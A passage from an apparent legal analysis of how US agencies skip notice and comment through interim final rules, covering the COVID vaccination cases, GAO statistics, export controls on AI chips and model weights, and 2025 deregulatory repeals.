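*Little Sisters* would give little protection to an agency that used an interim final rule to delay an AI release for a few weeks. The delay would probably end before the agency could answer comments and issue a final rule, so a court would review the interim rule itself and the agency's claim of good cause.

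### Two vaccination rules, decided on the same day

In November 2021, OSHA issued an emergency temporary standard that required employers with 100 or more employees to have their workers either get vaccinated or wear masks and test weekly. It applied to roughly 84 million people, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report*. The same month, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) issued an interim final rule that required staff at hospitals and other facilities receiving Medicare or Medicaid money to be vaccinated unless they qualified for an exemption.

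OSHA had the easier procedural position, because its statute excused it from taking comments first, whereas CMS had to show good cause.

Both disputes reached the Supreme Court in December as emergency applications. The justices heard nearly four hours of argument on January 7 and ruled six days later, as SCOTUSblog reported. In each case the Court had to decide whether the government could enforce the rule while the lawsuits continued, so it was judging which side would probably win.

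In *NFIB v. OSHA*, the Court blocked the workplace standard by six votes to three because OSHA probably lacked the power to issue it. The Occupational Safety and Health Act lets the agency regulate dangers at work. According to OnLabor's *Today's News & Commentary* (2022), the majority saw COVID-19 as a "kind of universal risk", which people also face at home, at school and wherever else they gather. The majority expected Congress to speak clearly if it meant to give an agency so much power over so many people's health. It accepted that OSHA could regulate jobs in which the virus posed a special danger, such as laboratory research on it. But the agency had written one requirement for nearly all large employers, with few distinctions between kinds of work.

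The majority therefore did not need to decide whether employees were in grave danger or whether the standard was necessary, the two questions on which OSHA's asbestos standard had failed in 1984. OSHA withdrew the vaccination standard later that month.

In *Biden v. Missouri*, the Court voted five to four to let CMS enforce its vaccination rule. Federal law authorizes the health secretary to set conditions that the secretary "finds necessary in the interest of the health and safety" of patients. The majority thought the rule fit this language well, because an infected nurse could give the virus to a vulnerable patient. Faegre Drinker (2022), a law firm, pointed out that the language appears in the statutes for many, but not all, kinds of health facility, a gap the majority did not consider decisive.

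The Court then turned to good cause. According to NAAG's *Supreme Court Report*, the secretary had found that any further delay would endanger patients because the Delta variant was spreading and winter was approaching. The challengers replied that CMS had spent two months preparing the rule, suggesting that it could have made time for comments. The majority did not think two months was too long for a rule of this kind. In dissent, Justice Alito complained that the Court was letting the agency regulate first and listen later, after a delay the agency had not justified.

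The majority was more lenient about delay than some earlier courts, though two months is much shorter than the six to eight months that had troubled trial courts. CMS had to write conditions for many kinds of facility. An agency that wanted to stop a single AI release could presumably write its rule faster, so it should not count on being allowed two months.

The ruling also has less weight as a precedent than a full decision after trial, because it suspended two injunctions without finally deciding whether the rule was lawful. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2022), the Eighth Circuit then vacated the Missouri court's injunction, and the states asked the Supreme Court to review that decision.

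*A Major Question of Power* (Somin, 2022) treats the two rulings together as cases about the limits of executive authority. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were the only members of both majorities, so their view decided both outcomes. They accepted in both cases that COVID-19 was an emergency. CMS won because Congress had given it power over patients' safety, and the emergency excused it from taking comments first. OSHA was already allowed to skip comments, but it lost because its statute probably did not cover the danger it wanted to address, and the emergency could not give it authority that Congress had not.

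### An old problem during an emergency

CMS had lost an earlier case in which it used the pandemic to justify skipping public comment. On November 27, 2020, it published the Most Favored Nation Model, an interim final rule that would have tied what Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, paid for certain drugs to the lower prices paid in other countries. Most were drugs that doctors and clinics give to patients directly, such as cancer infusions. CMS claimed good cause, arguing that patients had a "particularly acute need" for affordable drugs during the pandemic, according to the court's opinion in *Ass'n of Cmty. Cancer Ctrs. v. Azar*.

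Groups representing clinics, doctors, patients and drug companies sued. One of them, the National Infusion Center Association, feared that the lower payments would immediately endanger its members' ability to care for patients, because many members operated on small margins. On December 23, in *Association of Community Cancer Centers v. Azar*, a federal court in Maryland temporarily barred CMS from carrying out the rule at all. The court found that CMS had rushed the rule through without the required notice and comment, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Association of Community Cancer Centers, et al. v. Azar II, et al*.

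High drug prices were a problem long before 2020, and CMS had sought comments on a similar plan in 2018. It could have proposed this one in the ordinary way. The vaccination rule, by contrast, responded to the virus itself, and health officials could point to a particular variant and season. An agency that invokes an emergency has to connect it to its rule. A year later, CMS rescinded the drug-price rule, which it had never put into practice, in another document titled *Most Favored Nation (MFN) Model* (2021).

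The Congressional Research Service also cites a 2021 decision in which a federal court in Florida rejected a claim of good cause based on COVID-19. Judges evidently did not accept the pandemic as good cause in every case, even though it was clearly an emergency.

### How often agencies skipped the proposal

These cases concern only a few rules, but GAO has studied a larger set. Agencies published 1,177 major rules during the three presidential terms from January 20, 2013, to January 20, 2025. GAO examined the 128 that agencies had labeled as interim final or direct final rules and had issued without a prior proposal. Of these, 116 were interim final rules and 12 were direct final rules. Two analysts read each rule independently, and a third resolved their disagreements.

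Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 interim final rules, or 71 percent. They found notice and comment contrary to the public interest in 75 of the 82, impracticable in 53 and unnecessary in 13, often citing more than one ground for the same rule. Of the other 34 interim final rules, 29 relied on another exception in the Act or on a separate statute.

Before the pandemic, agencies issued between three and ten of these major rules a year. They issued 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021. None of the 12 direct final rules dates from those years, so the whole increase came from interim final rules.

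The Paycheck Protection Program, which gave small businesses forgivable loans to keep paying their workers, accounted for many of the interim final rules issued during the pandemic. The Small Business Administration issued 30 for the program. For 14 of them, the agency relied only on Congress's instruction to skip the usual notice. For the other 16, it also claimed good cause, presumably as protection in case a court read the statute narrowly.

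GAO counted 55 rules that responded to the pandemic, including the 30 about loans. Agencies cited good cause for 41 of the 55. The other 14 must be the loan rules that relied on Congress alone. Agencies included information on costs and benefits in only 18 of the 55 rules, compared with 38 of the 41 interim final rules issued before the emergency.

From 2023, the annual numbers returned to roughly their earlier range. This is some evidence that *Little Sisters* did not lead agencies to stop issuing proposed rules, at least for major rules and up to January 2025. The pandemic makes the first years after the decision hard to interpret, and agencies may have been slow to test the limits of the ruling.

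Agencies invited comments on 115 of the 116 interim final rules and received them on 109. The number of comments per rule ranged from one to more than 120,000. Agencies later issued final versions of 52 rules, and for 49 of these they documented how they had considered the comments. They never finalized the other 64. According to the final version of the Administrative Conference's report, an agency must publish a final rule even if it decides to change nothing. Agencies may have seen no point in finalizing some of the pandemic rules once the programs they governed had ended.

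Two earlier counts provide a rough comparison. One is GAO's 2012 study, whose detailed figures appear in *Open Minds and Harmless Errors* (Hickman and Thomson, 2016). The other is Dan Bosch's 2020 count for the American Action Forum, which the Congressional Research Service reports.

| Count | Rules covered | Cited good cause | Invited comments | Had no later final rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2012 | 123 major rules issued without a proposal, 2003–2010 | 77% | 77 rules (63%) | 26 of those 77 (34%) |
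| Bosch, 2020 | Interim final rules under President Obama and in President Trump's first term | — | — | 69% under Obama, 82% under Trump |
| GAO, 2026 | 116 major interim final rules issued without a proposal, January 2013 to January 2025 | 82 rules (71%) | 115 rules (99%) | 64 rules (55%) |

GAO reports that agencies invited comments on 99 percent of the rules in its 2026 study, up from 63 percent in its 2012 study. Some of that increase probably comes from how GAO chose the rules. The 2012 study covered all major rules issued without a proposal, including those that agencies made final immediately and never opened for comment. The 2026 study covered only rules labeled interim or direct final, and an invitation to comment is part of what makes a rule interim.

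The share of rules without a later final version is easier to compare, since nearly all of the relevant rules in both GAO studies had invited comments. That share rose from about a third to more than half, which suggests that agencies became less likely to finish the process. The large number of pandemic rules may explain part of the rise. Bosch's figures are higher still, perhaps because that count included smaller rules, which agencies may have less reason to revisit. The figure for President Trump's first term is likely too high, because Bosch published it before the term ended, when agencies had had little time to replace their most recent interim rules.

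These counts don't show whether agencies were right to skip the proposal. GAO recorded the agencies' reasons but explicitly did not assess whether they were appropriate. A note that an agency considered the comments also doesn't show that they changed its mind. The 2026 study covers only major rules, which were about 4 percent of all the rules published in the period. Counts of this kind also don't distinguish an interim rule that a court blocks within a month from one that the Supreme Court allows.

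## Export controls on AI chips and model weights, 2018 to 2025

CMS had to justify skipping public comment when it ordered health workers to get vaccinated in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of civilian technology with military uses, rarely has to do so, because Congress has exempted its export rules from notice and comment and from most court review. BIS issued its first interim final rule on AI in January 2020, covering one kind of image-analysis software. It issued rules on AI chips in October 2022 and on model weights in January 2025, and it did not have to show good cause for any of these rules.

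Export law also gave the government the power to act, because BIS can require a license to export almost any American product and then refuse to grant one. Congress has not banned AI chips or models the way it banned unapproved drugs, but BIS can in effect create a ban itself, one product at a time. This power applies only to exports, so it fits a chip bound for Shanghai much better than a model released in the United States.

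### The Export Control Reform Act of 2018

The Export Control Reform Act authorizes the President to control exports for national security and foreign policy reasons, mainly through the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items and can require a license to export them, to ship them from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them within a foreign country. Earlier export statutes had expiration dates and sometimes lapsed, but this one has no end date, as Cremean (2025) notes in *AI Export Controls*, a student note in a Berkeley law journal.

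A single sentence in section 4821 of title 50, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts anything the government does under the export statute from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. BIS does not have to take comments, find good cause or wait 30 days. Because the Act's definitions don't apply either, it hardly matters whether BIS proceeds by rule or by order. The exemption also covers the chapter on court review, including arbitrary-and-capricious review and the power to stay an agency's action.

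BIS must still offer a hearing before it fines a company for breaking the rules, and two committees of Congress must receive advance notice and an explanation of proposed changes to the export regulations. The exemption does not mention section 552, which requires agencies to publish their general rules, so BIS presumably cannot bind a whole industry with secret rules.

The Export Administration Act of 1979 contained nearly the same exemption as section 4821, but the next paragraph stated Congress's intent that BIS's predecessors take comments before imposing controls "to the extent practicable". If a control had to take effect immediately, the department was supposed to take comments afterwards and reissue the regulation once it had fully considered them. This is close to the modern idea of an interim final rule. Section 4821 has no such paragraph, though BIS still usually invites comments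 as a matter of practice.

The 2018 Act does require public notice and comment in one place, the continuing process that section 4817 tells the President to run with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Under the U.S. Code, the process must also weigh how far foreign countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether they would keep it from spreading. According to *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments*, a client alert from the law firm Akin Gump, Congress chose this open process over a bill that would have let the committee that screens foreign investment review American companies' deals abroad.

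But section 4817 also lets Commerce avoid the wait by setting interim controls on a technology identified through the process, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". The Act also authorizes BIS to add items to its control list without relying on section 4817.

The open process produced few controls on AI. In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on 14 broad categories of emerging technology, including AI. Many commenters objected to controlling whole categories before anyone had assessed the risks of particular products. Cremean attributes BIS's later caution about AI software partly to this response. BIS put most of its effort into hardware and used faster tools.

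### Letters, a holding category and rules

The fastest tool is the "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a license for specified exports. The export regulations allow BIS to send one when it sees an unacceptable risk that the items will be put to a prohibited use, such as use by a foreign military intelligence service. An official can give the notice orally if a written one follows within two working days. The letter binds the company on receipt. BIS does not publish these letters, so the public usually learns of one only when the company tells its investors.

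A letter has no expiry date, but BIS can withdraw it as easily as it sent it. In late May 2025 BIS told the main suppliers of chip-design software, including Synopsys and Cadence, that they needed licenses to sell to China. In early July, after a trade agreement with China, it told them the requirement no longer applied. The letters acted as a temporary hold on software exports for about five weeks, and the companies had no hearing before BIS imposed the hold or lifted it. The timing suggests that the government used the hold as leverage in trade negotiations, which a law meant for safety emergencies would need to prevent.

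The 1979 Act placed more limits on another emergency power. To stop an imminent violation of export law, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order, without a prior hearing, barring someone from exporting. The order had to describe the expected violation and explain why there was no hearing. It lasted at most 180 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after offering a hearing. If the exporter appealed, an administrative law judge had 10 working days to make a recommendation and the Secretary had five more to decide. The exporter could then appeal to the D.C. Circuit, which could cancel an arbitrary order. BIS still issues these temporary denial orders against people who seem about to break the law. A company that has done nothing wrong may instead receive an "is informed" letter, which comes with fewer protections.

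BIS's next fastest tool is 0Y521, a holding category it added to the control list in 2012. The category is for items that deserve control but do not yet have a permanent entry. Unlike a letter, a listing binds everyone, so BIS publishes it. The listing lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, by one year each time, if the United States has asked its partners in an international export-control group to adopt the same control. For any longer extension, a senior official must find that it serves national security or foreign policy.

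BIS used the category for its first AI control, an interim final rule that took effect on January 6, 2020. The rule covered software for training a neural network to find objects in satellite images and similar data. It applied only if the software had certain features, including a graphical interface that let the user pick out examples of the object. Exporters needed a license for every country except Canada. BIS took comments afterwards and extended the listing when the first year ran out. The rule was narrow and affected few companies, which is perhaps why it attracted little opposition.

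An ordinary interim final rule takes longest to prepare, because BIS has to write a lasting policy and agree it with other departments.

### Exports that never leave the country

Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If exporting source code to China requires a license, a company in California needs one before it shows the code to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen. For someone with several nationalities, BIS normally looks at the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not cover US permanent residents or people with asylum.

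Deemed export rules give BIS some authority inside American AI companies, since many of their researchers may be foreign citizens. A license requirement on a model's weights could force a company to deny some of its own staff access to them. BIS can limit this effect when it writes a rule, as it did in 2022 when it left deemed exports out of the main chip controls.

The concept works less well for the public. A customer who asks a model questions over the internet does not receive its source code or weights. The regulations generally do not cover published technology, so weights that a developer has already posted for anyone to download are largely beyond BIS's control. Khawam (2026) makes this point in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* and argues that controls still work, but only at the right chokepoints. To be useful, a hold on a release would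 need to come before publication.

### The chip rules

The chip controls began with letters to chipmakers. On August 26, 2022, the U.S. government told Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to sell its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. Nvidia warned investors that it could lose about $400 million in sales that quarter. Its competitor AMD received a similar letter.

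Six weeks later, on October 7, BIS released an interim final rule that extended the requirement it had placed on particular companies to exporters generally. The rule added advanced AI chips to the control list and restricted exports to China for supercomputers and advanced chip factories. Some of it took effect that day and the rest within two weeks. BIS accepted comments until January 31, 2023, after extending the original December deadline.

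The new control covered only chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower connections, so the rule did not cover them. In October 2023 BIS issued another interim final rule, in which it responded to comments on the first, dropped the connection-speed test and added a measure of processing power per unit of chip area. Companies had until November 17 to comply, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the new requirement already applied to several of its chips.

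In April 2025 the government also began requiring a license to export the H20 to China, although Nvidia had designed the chip to stay below the 2023 limits. Nvidia said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. By August, Commerce had started to grant licenses. BIS imposed and then eased the restriction without amending the thresholds.

Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) lists three interim final rules between December 2024 and January 2025 alone. The December rule added controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and extended American control over some foreign-made products that depend on American technology. One of the January rules added checks on who was ordering advanced chips from foreign factories. Each new interim rule changed parts of the earlier ones, so the industry had binding rules for years without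 a settled final version.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The other January rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was the most ambitious. BIS released it on January 13, a week before President Biden left office, and it took effect that day. It required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions and quotas that determined who could have them.

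According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, 18 allies faced almost no restriction. Most other countries had a cap on the chips they could receive, which they could raise through an agreement with the United States or strict data center security. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could not buy the chips. American and allied companies with permission to build beyond the caps had to keep 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allies.

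The rule also put model weights on the control list for the first time, under a new entry, 4E091, which covered models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, about the same threshold as in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Nobody could send such weights to the embargoed countries. In most other countries, only companies with headquarters in the United States or an allied country could store them, and only in highly secure data centers.

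Entry 4E091 exempted models with published weights, however capable they were. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open ones, because controlling them would have achieved little. A developer could therefore avoid the control by publishing its weights, which makes 4E091 a poor template for a hold on release. The entry was meant to keep secret weights out of foreign hands, on the assumption that developers had commercial reasons to keep them secret.

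The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until May 15. Some security requirements for data centers did not apply until January 15, 2026. BIS explained that the rule placed new requirements on a fast-moving global industry, and that companies should have time to study it and comment before they had to comply. The agency received 67 comments by mid-May. Although the rule was already law, the public had almost as much time as it would have had with an ordinary proposal.

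### Did Commerce rescind the rule?

Two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department said in a press release that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised a replacement. Many people took this as the end of the rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) quoted Nvidia welcoming the change "with the AI Diffusion Rule revoked", and several law firms used similar headlines.

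The press release was ambiguous because Commerce published two versions, which GAO later compared in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce had "announced" a rescission in the web version but "initiated" one in the PDF. It told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished the rescission.

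| Date | What the government did | Status of the Diffusion Rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| January 13, 2025 | BIS put the rule into effect | In force, with compliance due from May 15 |
| May 13, 2025 | Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule | Legally in force, but unenforced |
| May 12, 2026 | GAO decided that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule | Legally in force, but unenforced |
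| November 19, 2026 | BIS rescinded the rule through a new interim final rule | Mostly removed from the regulations |

Accounts that said the AI Diffusion Rule was rescinded in May 2025 were about 18 months early. During that time, companies had to choose whether to follow the published regulation or a press release. In June 2025, Felice Laird, a former Commerce official, told a meeting of a BIS advisory committee that the situation was "really scary". She would have advised a client to follow the published rule, Export Compliance Daily reported in *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* says the status of model weights was especially unclear because BIS had not specifically addressed it.

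Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether Commerce should have sent the announcement to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit a new rule to both houses and to GAO before it takes effect, and Congress can then vote to cancel it. Section 4821 does not exempt export controls from the Act. Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO replied that Commerce had suspended the requirements for everyone, without any process for reconsidering, and was acting as though the rule no longer existed. That changed companies' rights and duties, so the announcement counted as a rule under the Act.

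GAO's decision did not restore enforcement, and GAO cannot force an agency to comply. Pillsbury, a law firm that advises exporters, noted that BIS had not submitted the announcement to Congress or said whether it would. The firm also warned that the government normally has five years to penalize an export violation. A later administration might in theory pursue a company for ignoring a rule that this one had told its officials not to enforce, though the company could argue that it had relied on the announcement.

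Critics also blamed the policy for weakening the controls on China. FDD (2026), a think tank that favors tighter controls, argued that Commerce had partly suspended restrictions on selling high-end chips to Chinese companies. On May 31, 2026, Commerce issued guidance that sales to those companies' subsidiaries outside China required a license. FDD inferred from the guidance that American firms had already made illicit sales, but the guidance alone does not establish that.

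In November 2026, BIS finally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, which it said it had never enforced. It did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule mainly about Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers. The new rule took effect on publication, and BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it removed the 4E091 entry on model weights but kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of American control over certain foreign-made advanced computing products.

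The entry on model weights was therefore still formally law in June 2026, when Commerce used export controls against Anthropic. BIS no longer has a general control on weights as such, but it can still write to individual companies.

### Almost no court review

A company that dislikes an export control has few ways to challenge it. It can sue the federal government only if a law waives the government's immunity. The Administrative Procedure Act usually provides that waiver, but section 4821 removes it. In 2023 a federal court in Colorado dismissed *Glimp v. Department of Commerce* because the plaintiff had not identified another waiver.

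A company can still argue that BIS plainly exceeded its legal powers (acted *ultra vires*) or violated the Constitution. FedEx argued both after BIS held it strictly liable for carrying packages that contained controlled items, saying it could not police the contents of every parcel. The district court ruled against FedEx in 2020, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed in 2022. Cremean described it as the only case to have challenged how the government applied the 2018 Act, although *Glimp* also involved BIS. She presents the district court's approach as arbitrary-and-capricious review, but the test she quotes, whether the rules were "rationally related to a legitimate government interest", is a constitutional test that is even more lenient. A court applying it would not ask whether BIS had considered the evidence properly.

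Constitutional challenges to export controls have sometimes done better when the export is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. The holding did not settle whether the controls were lawful, and a model's weights are harder to treat as expression than a program written by a person.

A defendant can also raise objections in a criminal case. But in 1991, in *United States v. Helmy*, the Ninth Circuit held that the lack of a statutory way to challenge export regulations did not violate due process. The Supreme Court, by contrast, assured the Toubys that they could contest a temporary drug listing at trial. No court appears to have ruled on the validity of the chip rules or the Diffusion Rule, and their main targets, Nvidia and its competitors, have preferred to redesign their products and lobby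 the government.

### For and against the exemption

The argument for the exemption resembles the one in the price-control cases. If BIS proposed a chip control and waited for comments, Chinese buyers could stock up before it took effect. The reasons for a control may also depend on secret intelligence, or on negotiations with allies that publicity would spoil. Judges know little about either, and a stay could let the goods leave before the case ended, after which nobody could recall shipped chips or published weights.

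These arguments justify acting quickly, but they don't justify letting BIS ignore comments once the control is in place or preventing courts from ever reviewing whether it had reasons. Public comment might have caught the gap in the chip thresholds. Nvidia's engineers knew how to slow a chip's connections, and other specialists whom BIS could have heard probably did too. But Nvidia had the best information and little reason to volunteer it, and BIS needed a year to close the gap even after taking comments.

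Under the 2018 Act, the government is to use export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the economy, and only to the extent necessary. Cremean relies on these instructions to argue for narrow controls on AI. Without ordinary court review, however, an exporter has little chance of enforcing them, and Congress is the main check. Congress did not vote down the Diffusion Rule, and the next administration suspended it by press release. The same exemption that let BIS impose a worldwide licensing system without first proposing it also made it hard to challenge how Commerce stopped applying it.

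The argument from urgency is also weakest for the Diffusion Rule. BIS gave companies four months to comply, so it could have published a proposal and taken comments in the same period. The new administration could then have dropped the plan without 18 months in which the law and the government's practice differed. The letters to Nvidia in August 2022 are easier to defend because they covered a few identified products and BIS replaced them with a published rule within six weeks. The 1979 Act's instructions would have worked in both cases, since they provided for comments first where practicable, and otherwise for immediate action followed by a final regulation that took the comments into account.

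## Good cause used to remove rules, 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security can skip public comment on export controls, but most agencies have no such exemption and normally have to take comments before they repeal a rule. In 2025 the White House told agencies that they had good cause to skip this step when the old rule was unlawful. Few agencies relied on that theory, so courts have hardly tested it. But courts reviewed several other rules that agencies had issued without the usual public comment, and timing affected the results as much as evidence did.

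### The April 2025 memorandum

In February 2025, President Trump gave agencies 60 days to identify unlawful regulations. In an April 9 memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, he told them to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations without notice and comment wherever the good-cause exception allowed it.

The memorandum listed ten Supreme Court decisions to check regulations against. They included *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency can claim certain powers of vast economic and political significance. Trump said agencies would have good cause because keeping an unlawful rule was contrary to the public interest, and because comments were unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling required the repeal as a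 matter of law.

A month later Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, explained how agencies should carry out the repeals in *Guidance Implementing the President's Memorandum Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* (2025). In most cases an agency would publish a single document that explained why the rule was unlawful, addressed good cause and repealed the rule. An agency that decided to keep a rule it had flagged had to send Clark's office a one-page explanation, so repeal became the default. Agencies normally have to consider the interests of people who have planned around a rule. Clark expected the case for repeal to outweigh those interests "in all but the most unusual cases" and told agencies to analyze them quickly.

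Clark's criteria also went well beyond rules that are unlawful on their face. Agencies were to consider whether a rule's benefits justified its costs, and whether its basic assumptions still held. An agency can't settle those questions by reading a statute, and companies and the public often have useful evidence about them.

### Is an unlawful rule good cause?

The lawyer Eli Nachmany defended the memorandum in *"Good Cause" to Deregulate*, a post on a law journal's blog. He argued that many regulations rest on readings of statutes that courts would no longer accept, and that enforcing a regulation that goes beyond the law undermines the President's constitutional duty to execute the laws faithfully. He also quoted the D.C. Circuit's remark that there is generally "no public interest in the perpetuation of unlawful agency action". If so, delaying the repeal of an unlawful rule to take comments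 harms the public.

Shaw, in *Setting the Record Straight on the APA's "Good Cause" Exception*, replied that the Act's test is whether notice and comment would be contrary to the public interest, not whether the old rule is. The D.C. Circuit had rejected a similar shift in focus in *Mack Trucks*. Notice can defeat the purpose of a price freeze, but seldom that of a repeal, which will have the same effect a few months later. The other ground, that comments are unnecessary, is for minor rules, and the administration was targeting important ones.

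Nachmany also assumes that the agency is right about the law. In 1982 the D.C. Circuit held that an agency had to take comments before repealing a rule even if it believed the rule was defective, because the public might dispute the defect. Hart-Curran and Kranz add that *Loper Bright* governs how courts read statutes and does not require agencies to discard their rules. In that case, the Supreme Court said that its earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions still stood. An agency that has found a legal flaw usually still has choices, such as repealing only part of the rule or phasing it out.

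The theory is strongest when a court has already struck down the specific rule, or Congress has vetoed it, and the agency only has to remove the text. It may apply slightly more broadly. In February 2026 the D.C. Circuit excused an agency from explaining a change of position more fully because the court agreed that the statute left the agency no choice. But that case wasn't about good cause, and it helps only an agency whose reading of the statute a court later accepts.

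According to Lewis, in *The Trump Administration's Latest Strategy to Rush Deregulation*, an agency argued in 2025 that it did not need to take comments on a rule because the rule followed the best reading of the statute. Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas could not find any court that had accepted this argument, and he rejected it.

### How far agencies followed

By October 2025, Clark was complaining that agencies did not "appear to be fully maximizing their energy" on repeals, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The deregulation machine hits bureaucratic resistance*. The institute, which favors deregulation, agreed that few agencies had used good cause to remove unlawful rules.

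Clark issued new guidance that month. E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda* reports that his office would take 28 days to review most deregulatory actions but no more than 14 for repeals of facially unlawful rules. The guidance treated detailed records and public comment as unnecessary when the case for repeal was purely legal, according to *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. One of the year's directives described *Little Sisters* as the Supreme Court's "full endorsement" of acting first and answering comments later, according to a list in the Yale Journal on Regulation. That overstates the decision, which left open whether the departments had good cause.

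Some supporters of deregulation also had doubts. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *OIRA Urges Agencies to Invoke APA Good-Cause Exception for Unlawful Rules* calls the exception appropriate for some repeals but describes an earlier "leery" attitude toward relying on it. If a court found that an agency had wrongly skipped public comment, the agency would have to start the repeal again.

The most prominent repeal by interim final rule only partly fits the theory. The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations on environmental reviews in February 2025, before the April memorandum. It gave several reasons, including that Trump had revoked the executive order under which it had issued the regulations.

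A few agencies went further and claimed that the President's instructions left them nothing to decide. In April 2025 the Department of Energy repealed a rule on the flow of water from showerheads within a week of an executive order to do so. It took no comments and gave no explanation beyond the order. Hart-Curran and Kranz found no lawsuit, perhaps because nearly all showerheads already met the standard. A year later, fisheries officials used a similar argument to reopen a marine national monument to commercial fishing, and conservationists sued. The officials may have trouble defending that argument, because in December 2025 a federal court in Massachusetts ruled that a presidential directive was not a sufficient explanation for pausing federal permits for wind farms.

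The administration's overall use of the exceptions does not look unusual. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that agencies skipped notice and comment for about 31 percent of the final rules issued from January 20 to July 31, 2025. That is below the shares GAO found for 2003 to 2010, though the two counts may not be strictly comparable. The share could still rise, because in March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services dropped its 1971 policy of taking comments on rules about grants and benefits, which the Act exempts from notice and comment.

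### Truck drivers and the evidence of danger

States issue commercial driver's licenses under federal standards set by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA). Until 2025, people whose permanent home was abroad could generally get one if they had permission to work in the United States. On September 29, 2025, an interim final rule limited eligibility within this group to holders of three kinds of visa. The FMCSA said states could not check these drivers' records in other countries, and it cited five crashes that year that had killed 12 people.

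In *Jorge Lujan v. FMCSA* (2025), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to suspend the entire rule while the case continued. The majority thought the FMCSA would probably lose on good cause because its own figures contradicted its claim about safety. The drivers covered by the rule held about 5 percent of commercial licenses, but the five crashes were only about 0.2 percent of the 2,399 fatal crashes involving large trucks and buses so far that year. The agency had also conceded that it did not have enough evidence of a link between a driver's home country and safety. It expected less experienced drivers to replace the ones it was removing, which could make the roads more dangerous.

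Judge Henderson, dissenting, pointed out that the FMCSA had cited "at least" five crashes as examples and had never said there were no others. That is a fair criticism of the 0.2 percent figure. But 5 percent of 2,399 is about 120, so these drivers would look as dangerous as everyone else only if the agency had left out more than a hundred crashes. If the agency had a fuller count, it should have included that count in the rule.

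Henderson's better argument relied on the FMCSA's prediction that if it proposed the rule first, drivers about to become ineligible would rush to get licenses. The agency had evidence of a similar rush in the past. After it announced in June 2021 that new training requirements would apply from February 2022, the number of licenses issued rose steadily, and it nearly doubled in the month before the deadline. The challengers disputed whether the deadline had caused the increase, but Henderson would have deferred to the agency on that.

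This is more than the government offered in *Tennessee Gas*, where it had no evidence that companies would build pipelines faster. The majority did not answer the point and discussed good cause only in terms of safety. An agency that can't show that its rule prevents harm may gain little by proving that people would try to get around it. An agency that wanted to hold back an AI model would therefore need evidence about both the model's danger and the developer's likely reaction.

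The majority found two other probable defects. First, the FMCSA had not consulted the states, although its statute required it to. The agency said consultation was impracticable, but the statute made no exception for impracticability, and good cause under the Administrative Procedure Act does not excuse an agency from a duty under another law. Second, the FMCSA had dismissed the cost to drivers as minimal while elsewhere describing the license as a valuable economic credential.

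The order rested on a prediction about who would win, not a final judgment, but it took the rule out of force six weeks after publication.

### Steel mills and a moot question

In 2024 EPA gave steel mills one or two years to meet most of its new standards for hazardous air pollution. After the change of president, it postponed those deadlines to April 2027 through an interim final rule published on July 3, 2025. EPA claimed that notice and comment was impracticable because some deadlines were imminent and the mills could not meet them.

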